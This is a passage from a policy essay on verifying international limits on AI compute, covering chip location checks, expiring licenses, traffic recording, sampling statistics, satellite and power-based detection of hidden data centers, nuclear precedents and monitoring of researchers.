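Suppose an owner has declared a chip in Singapore but has moved it to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away. A server in Singapore that queried the chip would wait at least 17 milliseconds for an answer, whatever the route. An answer after 2 milliseconds would rule out Shenzhen. An answer after 20 milliseconds would not show which city the chip is in, because it could be in Singapore on a slow network. Owners can make a chip look farther away than it is but never closer, so a sensible rule would require a fast answer.

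The method can distinguish countries but not neighboring buildings, so a rival could move chips from a declared hall to an unlisted one across town and still pass. The signature is also weaker evidence if someone extracts the key, since an ordinary computer in Singapore could then answer for a chip in Shenzhen.

### Licenses that expire

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by RAND researchers, discusses a stronger measure called offline licensing. The verifier issues a digitally signed license for a particular chip and a limited amount of work. The chip checks the signature and counts down the remaining work as it computes. When the license runs out, the chip slows drastically until it receives a new one.

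A guardian with this power would not have to find a missing chip, because the chip would soon become useless without a renewal. A thief could still use up whatever was left on the license:

FLOP before the chips slow down = n × r × u × L

Here n, r and u are the number of chips, the speed of each and the share of that speed achieved, as before, and L is the length of the license in seconds at full use. If a rival seized 100,000 H100s at u = 0.4 just after a renewal, it could perform 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP under a one-week license. Under a four-week license it could perform 9.7 × 10^25, nearly a complete run of 10^26. Licenses would therefore have to be short, which an AI that could renew millions of them a day would manage easily.

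Whoever can withhold a license can switch off other people's computers, for good or bad reasons. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any refusal. Alternatively, the owner could issue its own licenses from a few known chips while the verifier watched. The guardian would then know which chips were running but could not stop them.

### Recording traffic

Neither method shows what a chip is computing. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya proposes recording the data that flows through a data center's cables without letting the verifier see it.

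A device called a network tap copies the traffic and calculates a hash of each piece. A hash is a short fingerprint of data, and nobody can practically construct different data with the same hash. The tap signs the hashes and sends only those to the verifier, while the owner keeps the data. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the owner has to load the matching data into a sealed on-site computer system. That system checks the data against the hashes, works out whether the declared work explains the traffic, and releases only an answer in a format both sides agreed on beforehand.

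The verifier already has the hashes when it chooses what to inspect, so the owner cannot alter the recorded data without causing a mismatch. Neither side has to trust the other's chips, because several devices from different makers calculate the same hashes and the owner receives a copy of everything the tap sends out.

Baker and colleagues note that taps between servers miss the traffic among chips inside each server. Covering that traffic would mean redesigning hardware that is often proprietary or packaged with the chip. Taps are also useless for checking what a data center computes if the traffic is encrypted and the owner does not share the key.

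### Repeating a sample of the work

Developers usually save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. To check a declared training run, a verifier chooses one interval at random, loads the checkpoint at its start, repeats the training with the declared code and data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. It can check inference similarly, by rerunning a recorded request through the declared model. The owner's secrets stay protected if the verifier supplies and secures the machines while the owner controls what information leaves them.

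The results rarely match exactly, partly because chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. The verifier therefore has to accept near matches, which could let some cheating go undetected. Baker and colleagues also warn that a developer might be able to fake checkpoints for training that never happened, so the verifier needs further tests to detect them.

Repeating declared work does not reveal what else the chips did, so Baker and colleagues propose sensors that measure electricity use, temperature or electromagnetic signals. The verifier could then compare the chips' total activity with the declared work. A developer could still hide other work by claiming that its chips run less efficiently than they do. If they reach 40 percent of their top speed, it could report 36 percent and use a tenth of its computing for something else. In a data center with 100,000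 H100s, that tenth could complete 10^26 FLOP in about 290 days. The verifier therefore has to know how fast the declared work should run, which is an unsolved research problem.

### How many samples are enough

Repeating all the work would take as much computing as the work itself, so a guardian would have to rely on samples. If a share p of the work is undeclared, one random sample misses it with probability 1 − p, and n samples all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of catching it at least once is therefore

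1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1 percent of the work is undeclared and the guardian checks 300 random samples, the chance of finding at least one undeclared computation is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. This chance doesn't depend on the total amount of work, so 300 samples work as well for a billion computations as for a million.

The table applies the formula to a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents. The last two rows show the largest hidden clusters that a guardian could overlook in the earlier examples, first for a dangerous model trained with 10^26 FLOP and then for one trained with 10^25 FLOP.

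| Undeclared share | H100-equivalents | Samples for a 95% chance | Samples for a 99% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 percent | 200,000 | 300 | 460 |
| 0.16 percent | 32,000 | 1,900 | 2,900 |
| 0.016 percent | 3,200 | 18,700 | 28,800 |

Those examples allowed 60 days to find a project. In that time, 20 million chips produce about 29 billion chip-hours. If each sample is one hour of one chip's record, 28,800 samples cover about one chip-hour in a million.

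This small a sample is enough only if the formula's assumptions hold. The samples must be independent, which in practice means the owner cannot predict them. Every workload must be in the record, because sampling cannot find work that was left out. The guardian must also recognize undeclared work whenever it samples it. If it recognizes such work only half the time, 300 samples give it about a 78 percent chance of catching an owner who cheats on 1 percent of the workloads.

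False alarms may be a bigger problem. If 1 sample in 100 fails for innocent reasons, at least one of 300 samples will fail at an honest site about 95 percent of the time. At a site with 1 percent undeclared work, that would happen more than 99 percent of the time, so a single failure is weak evidence of cheating. Cankaya's example of an innocent failure is a cosmic ray that flips a bit in a chip's memory and makes a hash fail. He wants both sides to learn the usual causes of false alarms before the system goes into use, and to agree on how an investigation proceeds from a failed check to a finding of error or bad faith.

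Cankaya is optimistic about sampling because a cheat has to pass every check to stay hidden. This deters a government that fears exposure, but a rival that expects to have its dangerous model before anyone can react may not care. The guardian would therefore have to sample early in the project and act quickly on the results.

### The six-layer scheme

Baker and colleagues organize these methods around four claims that a verifier would have to confirm:

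- Declared work happened as the owner described it.
- Declared work follows the rules, for example because the model has passed the required safety tests.
- Known data centers did no large amount of undeclared work.
- Nobody has a large hidden data center or a large scattered collection of chips.

If all four claims are true, every large use of AI chips complies. A cheat will target the claim that is easiest to fake, so the system is roughly as strong as its weakest check. Repeating samples tests the first claim, and traffic records and power sensors test the third. Location checks and licenses help with the fourth, though searching for undeclared sites also takes other methods.

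They then propose six layers, each a set of methods meant to cover all four claims by itself. If one layer fails, another might still catch cheating.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in chips | Chips keep signed records of their work and can enforce licenses | Designers often put speed before security |
| Network taps | Separate devices record traffic between chips | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
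| Physical sensors | Measured activity has to match the declared work | Small amounts of cheating fit within the error |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff can report violations in confidence | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Staff interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent accounts | Staff may lie well |
| National intelligence | Governments spy on one another's projects | Outsiders can't easily confirm the findings |

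The three layers that rely on people need the least new technology. They work because large AI projects involve many people who might reveal a secret project. Baker and colleagues counted 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and these counts leave out many others, such as construction and maintenance staff. As AI takes over more of the research, fewer people may know enough to expose one.

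The scheme covers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. A guardian that assumes a dangerous model needs 10^24 FLOP would also have to watch clusters of about 320 H100s, which are well below the scheme's threshold. Baker and colleagues also doubt that verification can hold a fixed limit forever, because chips become more plentiful and methods more efficient. They would use verification to gain time for building defenses. A guardian meant to serve for as long as two centuries, like Goertzel's AI Nanny, would need an additional way to keep the limit in force.

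Cankaya covers less ground but makes more pessimistic assumptions. He assumes that the data center's owner is working with its government and all its domestic companies, and that the verifier is a hostile government trying to steal the owner's secrets. He would trust no chip made by the other side, even after inspection, which rules out relying on the first of Baker's six layers. He also wants a record that can identify each pass of data through a model, because he thinks knowing the total computation is not enough. His hardest case is an owner who secretly uses an approved model for a forbidden purpose, because such work differs from legitimate inference only in its content.

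*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report led by Ben Harack, also starts from pessimistic assumptions and concentrates on large data centers. It concludes that many international agreements could be verified without speculative technical advances. Baker and colleagues are more cautious. They found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but they expect determined cheats to get around the chip and device layers until research has advanced substantially. The two reports are compatible, because a method can rely on known technology and still need years of engineering and testing before a hostile government would trust it.

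### What exists today

Some of the required chip features already exist. Secure boot restricts a chip to approved system software. Confidential computing lets an approved program use several parties' data without showing it to any of them. Nvidia, Google, Huawei and Graphcore have built or announced versions of it, and Britain's AI Security Institute has used some of them in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined to test models confidentially.

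The security hardware built into chips has a poor record. A graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security device in 2020, and in 2024 Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's comparable technologies. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and companies now own several times as much computing power as those chips provide.

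The main argument for taps and sensors is that they can be added to chips already in use. Cankaya wants a system that technicians can install within weeks or months, using parts already on sale, for less than 10 percent of the cost of the hardware it monitors and ideally less than 1 percent. These are design targets, and nobody has yet built the complete system. Baker and colleagues estimate that precise monitoring might take a sensor or tap for every chip, so manufacturers would have to produce millions. One sensor per rack of servers would be much cheaper but would leave more room for error.

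### Location checks in US law

As of early December 2026, no US law required location checks on exported chips. The leading proposal is the Chip Security Act, introduced in both houses of Congress in May 2025. The bill would require exporters to tell the Commerce Department if they learned that a chip had left its authorized destination, according to the Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. By November the Senate had put the act into its draft of the annual defense bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), but the Trump administration had not endorsed it. Congress was still considering location trackers on December 3, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*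 (2026).

Even if the Chip Security Act passes, it may not lead to timed signals. The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, and periodic audits at the buyer's site would satisfy that requirement. Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert who read the bill, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that owners can prepare for a periodic audit and move the evidence before the inspectors arrive. The objection is sound because predictable visits violate the formula's assumption that samples are independent.

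The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor who was involved in the technical discussions, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm his account.

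On November 30, Nvidia began requiring newer cloud companies outside the United States to install Fleet Intelligence, software that uses server data and communication delays to judge whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The software covers more than 100,000 chips, probably about 1 percent of the world's AI computing power or less. Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery, but it has not disclosed any penalties for failing to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

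A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19 requires a license to send advanced chips to any data center that provides more than a set amount of remote computing to companies headquartered in China, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles), or about 750 H100s. To enforce the rule, officials have to know who is using the chips, which they can't learn from a location check.

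### Where these checks fail, and what a guardian could add

Many rules would depend on telling training from inference, since a guardian might let companies run approved models but forbid them to train stronger ones. Patterns in power use can help separate the two, but Baker and colleagues consider this method too coarse to be more than a supplement. Location checks, licenses and signed records depend on keys stored in chips, and anyone who extracts a key can forge the chip's answers. Even a perfect audit of the record would not detect work that runs on chips the verifier does not know about or that never crosses a tapped cable.

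A guardian AI would be far better than human inspectors at the routine parts of this work. Cankaya expects a system like his to screen millions of workloads a day, which no team of people could do. A guardian could audit every site continuously and at unpredictable times, and recheck old records whenever it learned of a new trick. It could also run its tests inside the sealed system, where Baker and colleagues think human testers would pose a greater risk to the owner's secrets. None of this takes unusual intelligence, so a capability cap would do little harm here.

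The guardian's audits would still be only as reliable as the devices that supply the data. Cankaya assumes that, for the foreseeable future, those devices will need physical protection by cameras, sensors or people, and that guards and inspectors should come from different backgrounds so that they can watch one another. A guardian without robots would need such people too. By his standard, it should also trust only monitoring chips made by its own side, so it would have to run a chip plant or trust whoever does.

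## Finding hidden data centers by their power, heat and construction

A guardian can audit only the data centers it knows about, so it would have to find any undeclared building where a rival runs unregistered chips. The chips are small and look like other electronics, but they use a great deal of electricity, and nearly all of it turns into heat that has to leave the building.

xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, provides a useful scale. It has 200,000 AI chips and a planned supply of about 300 MW, according to FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study from the Federation of American Scientists. That is 1.5 kW per chip, including the servers and the cooling. At this rate 100,000 chips draw 150 MW and 1,000 chips draw 1.5 MW. Sixteen chips, the largest cluster that the draft treaty would leave undeclared, draw 24 kW.

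The power needed for a given amount of computing depends on the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts 5,000 H100s at about 6 MW, or 1.2 kW each. Chinese chips need more power for the same computing. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100s and that its computers alone draw 170 MW, about 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent. A covert project limited to such chips would be easier to find than one using smuggled Nvidia hardware. Every project gets harder to find over time, because the computing power that chips deliver per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year.

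### Reading a site from above

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the institute builds its public database of large AI data centers. Analysts search satellite images for cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Many buildings have one of these, but the combination distinguishes an AI data center from a warehouse or factory.

The cooling equipment also gives away the size of the site:

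power of the computers = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

Epoch AI estimates the capacity of a cooling unit from the number and width of its fans. It divides by an overhead factor because the cooling system also removes heat from lights and power supplies. One Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters wide. The model gives a total capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. At 1.5 kW per chip, that would be enough for roughly 140,000 H100s. Where Epoch AI could check the model against other evidence, its estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of the reference value. The estimates can be badly wrong if analysts mistake one kind of cooling unit for another. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, that mistake produced an estimate of 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size.

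Construction is visible for longer than any other sign of a data center. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, and FAS says planning and building typically take 18 to 30 months. Free satellite images are sharp enough to show land clearing and new roofs. FAS used such images to follow a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its developer announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations.

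Images can also show that a site differs from its owner's paperwork. In Memphis, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, and photographs from a chartered plane showed 35. Neither company was hiding its site, so these cases provide little evidence of how well the method works against a government trying to hide a data center.

Purchases may give an even earlier warning. A data center needs many specialized parts besides chips, and Baker and colleagues suggest using suppliers' records to find undeclared sites. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) also recommends watching who buys the equipment. Orders for 150 MW of transformers or gas turbines that no known factory or town would explain would be a lead before construction began.

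### How small a site the searcher can see

The table uses 1.5 kW per chip. The comparison with homes scales up the estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that 6 MW would supply about 5,500 American homes.

| Chips | Power | American homes | What could reveal the site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 150 MW | 140,000 | Satellite images, construction work, power records, equipment orders |
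| 10,000 | 15 MW | 14,000 | Satellite images if nobody disguises the site, power records alongside other evidence |
| 1,000 | 1.5 MW | 1,400 | Mostly sales records and informers |
| 16 | 24 kW | 22 | Records of the chips themselves |

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates the size below which each detection method stops working. It puts the limit for satellites at about 10 MW, based on an image classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer. The classifier recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. The paper equates 10 MW with 10,000 H100s, but at Colossus's power use per chip it would be about 6,700.

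Smaller data centers are harder to find because their cooling equipment looks more ordinary. Large cooling towers are economical only above 5 to 10 MW. A 10 MW data center fits into about 2,000 square meters, and a row of cooling towers beside a building that small looks odd, since only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have even one. A 1 MW site can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A 100 kW data center fits into a 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units, of a type found on 43 percent of American commercial buildings.

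Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10 MW limit rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. The classifier's perfect score above 10 MW probably won't generalize. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside, although it can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips.

In the earlier examples, if a dangerous model needed 10^26 FLOP, the largest cluster a guardian could safely miss was 32,000 H100-equivalents. Such a cluster draws about 48 MW, well within what satellites can detect. At 10^25 FLOP the largest is 3,200, which draws 4.8 MW, and at 10^24 FLOP it is 320, which draws about half a megawatt. In the 90 days that those examples allow, 10,000 H100s perform about 3 × 10^25 useful FLOP. If satellites can find nothing smaller than 10,000 H100s, they protect the guardian only as long as a dangerous model needs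 more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

More efficient chips weaken the protection further. If computing power per watt keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, then in a little over three years a cluster of 32,000 H100-equivalents will need only 10 MW.

### Searching without an address

Confirming that a building is a data center is much easier than finding one. FAS considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, and Epoch AI usually starts with news, company announcements or other databases. For instance, after reading that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, its analysts searched images of the county, saw a large area of cleared land, and recognized the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana.

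By November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 45 percent of the world's deployed AI computing power (plausible range 30 to 78 percent). An earlier dataset of more than 500 systems, described in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), covered an estimated 10 to 20 percent of all AI supercomputers. Epoch AI concentrates on the biggest sites and does not try to list everything, so these figures are not detection rates. It warns that many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing power. Still, a public search has probably missed about half of the industry's computing power, even though the industry mostly advertises itself.

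A guardian AI could examine images of every large building in the world each month and compare them with earlier ones. Its main problem would be false alarms. If it checked a million buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would have 1,000 innocent suspects. Checking those against electricity records that wrongly flag one building in a hundred would leave 10, few enough to inspect. This works only if the two methods make unrelated mistakes, and both might flag a hospital with large chillers and constant power use.

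Heat helps narrow down the suspected sites. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, consider infrared images particularly promising for finding concealed data centers because so much heat is difficult to mask. Ordinary images can also show whether a known site is running. Epoch AI judged that one building at Huawei's site was in operation partly because the turning fans on its cooling towers had left colored streaks in a satellite image. For underground sites, seismic sensors might pick up the vibration of cooling machinery, but someone would have to place them nearby, so Koopmanschap and Barten consider them a way to confirm a suspicion.

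All these methods assume the hidden chips are at an unknown address. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* points out that a rival could also keep them in a secret room of a declared data center. Satellite images would show nothing unusual, because a data center is supposed to be there. Inspectors could compare the building with its plans, as nuclear inspectors do, and compare the electricity supplied with what the declared chips should use. Hiding another 10,000 chips at a declared site of 100,000 would add about 15 MW to its power use.

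### Electricity as evidence and as a lever

AI data centers tend to use the same amount of power day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. Utility records could therefore reveal a hidden site, but other customers have the same pattern, including other data centers, cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills and chemical plants. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, probably an undercount, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 100 kW. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the country, some of which use up to 500 MW.

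National electricity totals are too coarse to reveal a hidden data center. Economists have compared electricity use with reported growth to test Chinese economic statistics, and Wasil and colleagues suggest that a similar comparison could expose data centers. But American power plants generate about 500 GW on average, and a 150 MW data center would use 0.03 percent of that, far less than the power lost in transmission. A searcher would need the records of individual substations, which a foreign government can withhold or falsify.

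The power supply can be used to stop a data center project as well as to find it. A new data center usually needs a grid connection, which a utility can refuse, delay or supply in stages. In Memphis, the utility first gave xAI 150 MW and made the company wait for a new substation before it could have another 150 MW. Regulators can also act on a whole region at once, as in Texas, where a pause on grid approvals for data centers began in August 2026. A 2025 Texas law also lets the grid operator cut off large new customers during an emergency.

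Such a pause delays only projects that are still waiting for a connection, and it gives developers a reason to generate their own power, as xAI did with its gas turbines. Disconnecting a running site is quicker, but many data centers have enough diesel generators to run at full load for as long as they can get fuel, so a guardian would also have to control fuel deliveries.

If a data center generates its own power, the utility can't block it by refusing to supply electricity, and the utility's records no longer show the site. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that policies encouraging data centers to bring their own generators could make this normal. But turbines leave other evidence. They need a gas pipeline or fuel trucks, their exhaust stacks show up in images, and in the United States they need an air quality permit. Epoch AI finds the permit applications unusually informative because they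 often include blueprints and the owner's name.

Power is even less useful as a lever against governments, which can order their own utilities to connect a site and which control power sources that no utility meters. The United States has at least 100 naval reactors, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* found that a unified national project could expand the planned capacity in two states to 7.4 GW each with only about 2 percent of one state's generating capacity and 6 percent of the other's. At 1.5 kW per chip, 7.4 GW would run nearly five million H100s. Epoch AI expects that such a project would run short of chips before power.

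A guardian could therefore use electricity to slow companies in countries whose utilities cooperate. It could not rely on this to stop a determined state, which can switch power sources far more easily than it can replace an EUV machine.

### How long secret nuclear sites stayed hidden

No government is known to have hidden a large AI data center, so the closest precedents are secret nuclear sites. The dates below are approximate because governments disagree about when some of the work began.

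| Site or program | Work began | Exposed | What exposed it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iraq's uranium enrichment | 1982 | 1991 | A defector, and inspections after Iraq lost a war |
| Natanz, Iran | 2000 | 2002 | An announcement by an exile opposition group |
| Al Kibar, Syria | 2001 | 2007 | Photographs taken inside the building |
| Fordow, Iran | 2006 | 2009 | Western intelligence agencies |

Iraq's nuclear weapons program is the most worrying case for anyone who hopes to find data centers by their power use. It relied mainly on calutrons, which separate uranium isotopes with large electromagnets and use enormous amounts of electricity. International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites throughout the 1980s, and foreign intelligence services were watching the country, but nobody discovered how large the program was. After the 1991 Gulf War, a defector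 described the calutrons, and that June inspectors photographed trucks carrying calutron parts away.

American analysts noticed the building at Al Kibar in satellite images but could not tell what it was for. They became confident that it contained a nuclear reactor only after they saw photographs from inside. Israel bombed it in September 2007, before it began operating. Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain, is the most encouraging case. When American officials revealed it, they said they had been watching it for years. Iran had admitted its existence to the IAEA a few days earlier, apparently because it knew it had been found out.

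The Iranian sites in the table belonged to a much older program. The IAEA reported in 2003 that Iran had been developing enrichment centrifuges for 18 years, largely in secret. Satellite images usually became useful after analysts knew where to look, and in most of these cases they learned that from human sources, which the next section discusses.

A large data center should be easier to find than a modern enrichment plant because it uses so much more power. Enriching enough uranium for one bomb takes roughly 5,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort, and modern centrifuges use about 50 kWh per unit. The total is 250,000 kWh, which over a year averages just under 30 kW, about as much as 20 H100s use. A site with 100,000 H100s uses as much power as a city, while a plant enriching enough uranium for one bomb a year would use less than a large supermarket, even with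 older centrifuges that need several times more energy.

In other respects, an illicit data center is harder to detect than an illicit enrichment plant. An undeclared enrichment plant is proof of a violation because such plants are rare, whereas data centers are common, and a government can admit to having one while lying about its use. Nuclear work also leaves physical traces. In 2003, swabs that inspectors took at Iranian sites contained particles of highly enriched uranium, which contradicted Iran's account. Swabs from a data center could not show that its computers had trained a particular model.

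The biggest difference between a hidden data center and a secret nuclear program is speed. A nuclear program takes years to produce a weapon even after its plant is finished, so Iraq's nine years of secrecy were not enough. A hidden site with 100,000 H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. A guardian would have to find the site while the rival was still building it, because little time would be left once it was running.

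### How much computing power a state could hide

Koopmanschap and Barten give the most direct published estimates. They use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million H100-equivalents, of which 15.7 million have a known owner. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. They expect that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. This is a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

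A single site could not come close to that limit unnoticed. A million H100s would draw about 1.5 GW, five times as much as Colossus. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a searcher could not rule out a single hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if its owner actively concealed it, though they think the top of this range would be difficult to hide. The range is a judgment, because they say the effect of deliberate concealment is poorly understood. Intelligence agencies might be better at finding hidden sites than public evidence suggests.

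The chips for such a site would not be hard to find in a country with a large black market. CNAS's median estimate is that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, more than enough to fill a site at the top of the range if one buyer had them all.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues for tracking chips instead of relying on a search for sites, partly because a state could probably hide each of many 5,000-chip clusters. About 500 data centers above 10 MW already exist, and 5,000 chips need only 6 MW, so neither the building nor its power supply would stand out. According to the paper, AI chips are also not physically distinctive, and a state could disguise differences in the cooling equipment. A later section covers whether such clusters could train one model together.

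The second reason is that a search for data centers would turn up many irrelevant sites, since most data centers contain no AI chips. A 2024 estimate attributed more than 80 percent of all data center power to non-AI work, though that share has probably fallen since. Some data centers also run classified government networks, and their owners would refuse to let foreign inspectors in. Since inspectors would look for AI chips once inside, it may be simpler to track the chips from the beginning. The third reason is that the supply chain for chips is narrow.

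These are good reasons to build a registry first, but a registry cannot locate chips that disappeared before it existed, so searchers have to look for those. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip goes to a monitored site, searchers need to find hidden sites only once, when the agreement begins. After that, no new hidden sites can appear, and the chips in the old ones eventually wear out. If factories or shippers keep losing chips, searchers have to keep looking.

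### A 5 percent chance every month

Suppose a covert site takes two years to build and the guardian has a 5 percent chance of discovering it each month. The chance of discovery before the site is finished is then 1 − 0.95^24, or about 71 percent.

As in Gan's model, this would probably be enough to deter a government that has a lot to lose, but not enough for a guardian that has to prevent every attempt. A single project would have a 29 percent chance of succeeding. If three governments tried independently, the guardian would have only about a 36 percent chance of finding all three sites in time. To have a 99 percent chance of finding one site in time, it would need about a 17 percent chance of finding it each month.

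The 5 percent monthly chance of discovery is an assumption, and the nuclear cases suggest that it may be too high. The four in the table stayed hidden for a combined 240 months or so, which is one discovery every 60 months, or less than 2 percent a month. This average is crude. Intelligence agencies knew about at least one of the sites before the public did, which would raise the rate, but the table can't include programs that nobody has found, which would lower it.

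The formula also assumes that each month brings an independent chance of discovery, but a hidden site with no visible cooling equipment in January probably has none in June. Suppose half of all covert sites have a 10 percent chance of discovery each month and the other half have none. The average in the first month is 5 percent, as before, but after two years the guardian will have found only 46 percent of the sites, and it can never find more than half.

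A guardian AI would raise the chance of finding the first kind of site, because it could examine every new image, permit and equipment order on the day it appeared. It could also check old images to work out when construction began at a suspicious address. More frequent satellite passes would not help find the second kind. The guardian would need other evidence, such as accounts from the people who built the site or records of the payments for it.

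## Surveillance of researchers, money and communications

Even a data center that satellites cannot recognize needs people to design and run it, and money to pay them. A guardian that set out to control only hardware would end up watching people too, partly because a chip registry never accounts for every chip. Plan A, a 2026 proposal by the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to regulate AI chips together, relies on customer records to trace chips already sold. *Introducing Plan A*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the project expects to find 98.5 percent of them. Missing the other 1.5 percent of the stock at the end of 2025 would leave about 300,000 H100-equivalents untracked, far more than a guardian could safely overlook.

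The AI Futures Project's *Additional research for Plan A* also points out that algorithms spread to covert projects even when chips do not. A better training method uses no electricity until somebody runs it, and customs officers cannot find it in a shipment. The group also estimates that a Chinese government that began a year before an agreement could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence" of a violation, though its members had different intuitions about this and remain uncertain. Under this estimate, the United States could still suspect a violation, and information from people could settle what a suspicious building is for.

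### Following the researchers

Scher and colleagues think it is feasible to monitor researchers because so few people can do frontier AI work. They counted 2,708 named contributors to six leading models, and estimated a total of about 5,000 after allowing for companies such as Anthropic and xAI that publish too little to count. The most important group probably numbers in the hundreds. The head of Amazon's AGI laboratory said he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model with a giant budget. By contrast, about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, roughly a million work for the main chip companies, and millions or tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI.

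The draft treaty would have American and Chinese officials interview people who used to work on banned topics, track where they now work, and place auditors in organizations such as former AI laboratories. It could also pay people to do other work. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, similarly kept Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs. Paying 5,000 researchers $500,000 a year each would cost $2.5 billion a year, less than the price of 100,000 H100s.

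Monitoring researchers can reveal a project before it has any chips. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb in secret. A guardian AI could check for similar signs every day in every subfield by comparing publications, job changes and conference attendance. It would not need much intelligence to notice that forty specialists in the same technique had stopped publishing and attending conferences.

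A rival can avoid this by keeping its researchers visible, in ordinary jobs and regularly publishing unremarkable papers. It can also recruit people who aren't on any watchlist. Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice a large effort, but they concede that work on a different approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

### Whistleblowers

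Someone inside a covert project knows its purpose, which no chip registry records. American analysts similarly needed photographs from inside Al Kibar to establish what it was for. To make it safer to come forward, the draft treaty forbids retaliation, voids non-disclosure agreements that would stop a report, and offers asylum and safe travel to whistleblowers and their families. By contrast, nothing in the Non-Proliferation Treaty protects an informant from his own government. The asylum offer has precedents in American law. A 1949 act let in up to a hundred defectors a year with their families, and a 1992 act offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. Scher and colleagues leave cash rewards optional, because a government might see them as payments to its citizens for betraying it.

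The chance that a whistleblower exposes a secret depends heavily on how many people know it, and can be calculated with the formula used for random samples of declared work. If 500 people know the secret and each has a 0.2 percent chance of reporting it within a year, the chance of at least one report is about 63 percent. With 50 people it is under 10 percent, and a reward that doubled everyone's willingness to talk would raise it only to about 18 percent. The formula also treats the staff as a random group, whereas a state would choose loyal people and might keep their families within reach. Interviews are also vulnerable to intimidation, because the draft treaty lets the researcher's home government oversee them to prevent misconduct, so a frightened witness might have to speak in front of the people he fears.

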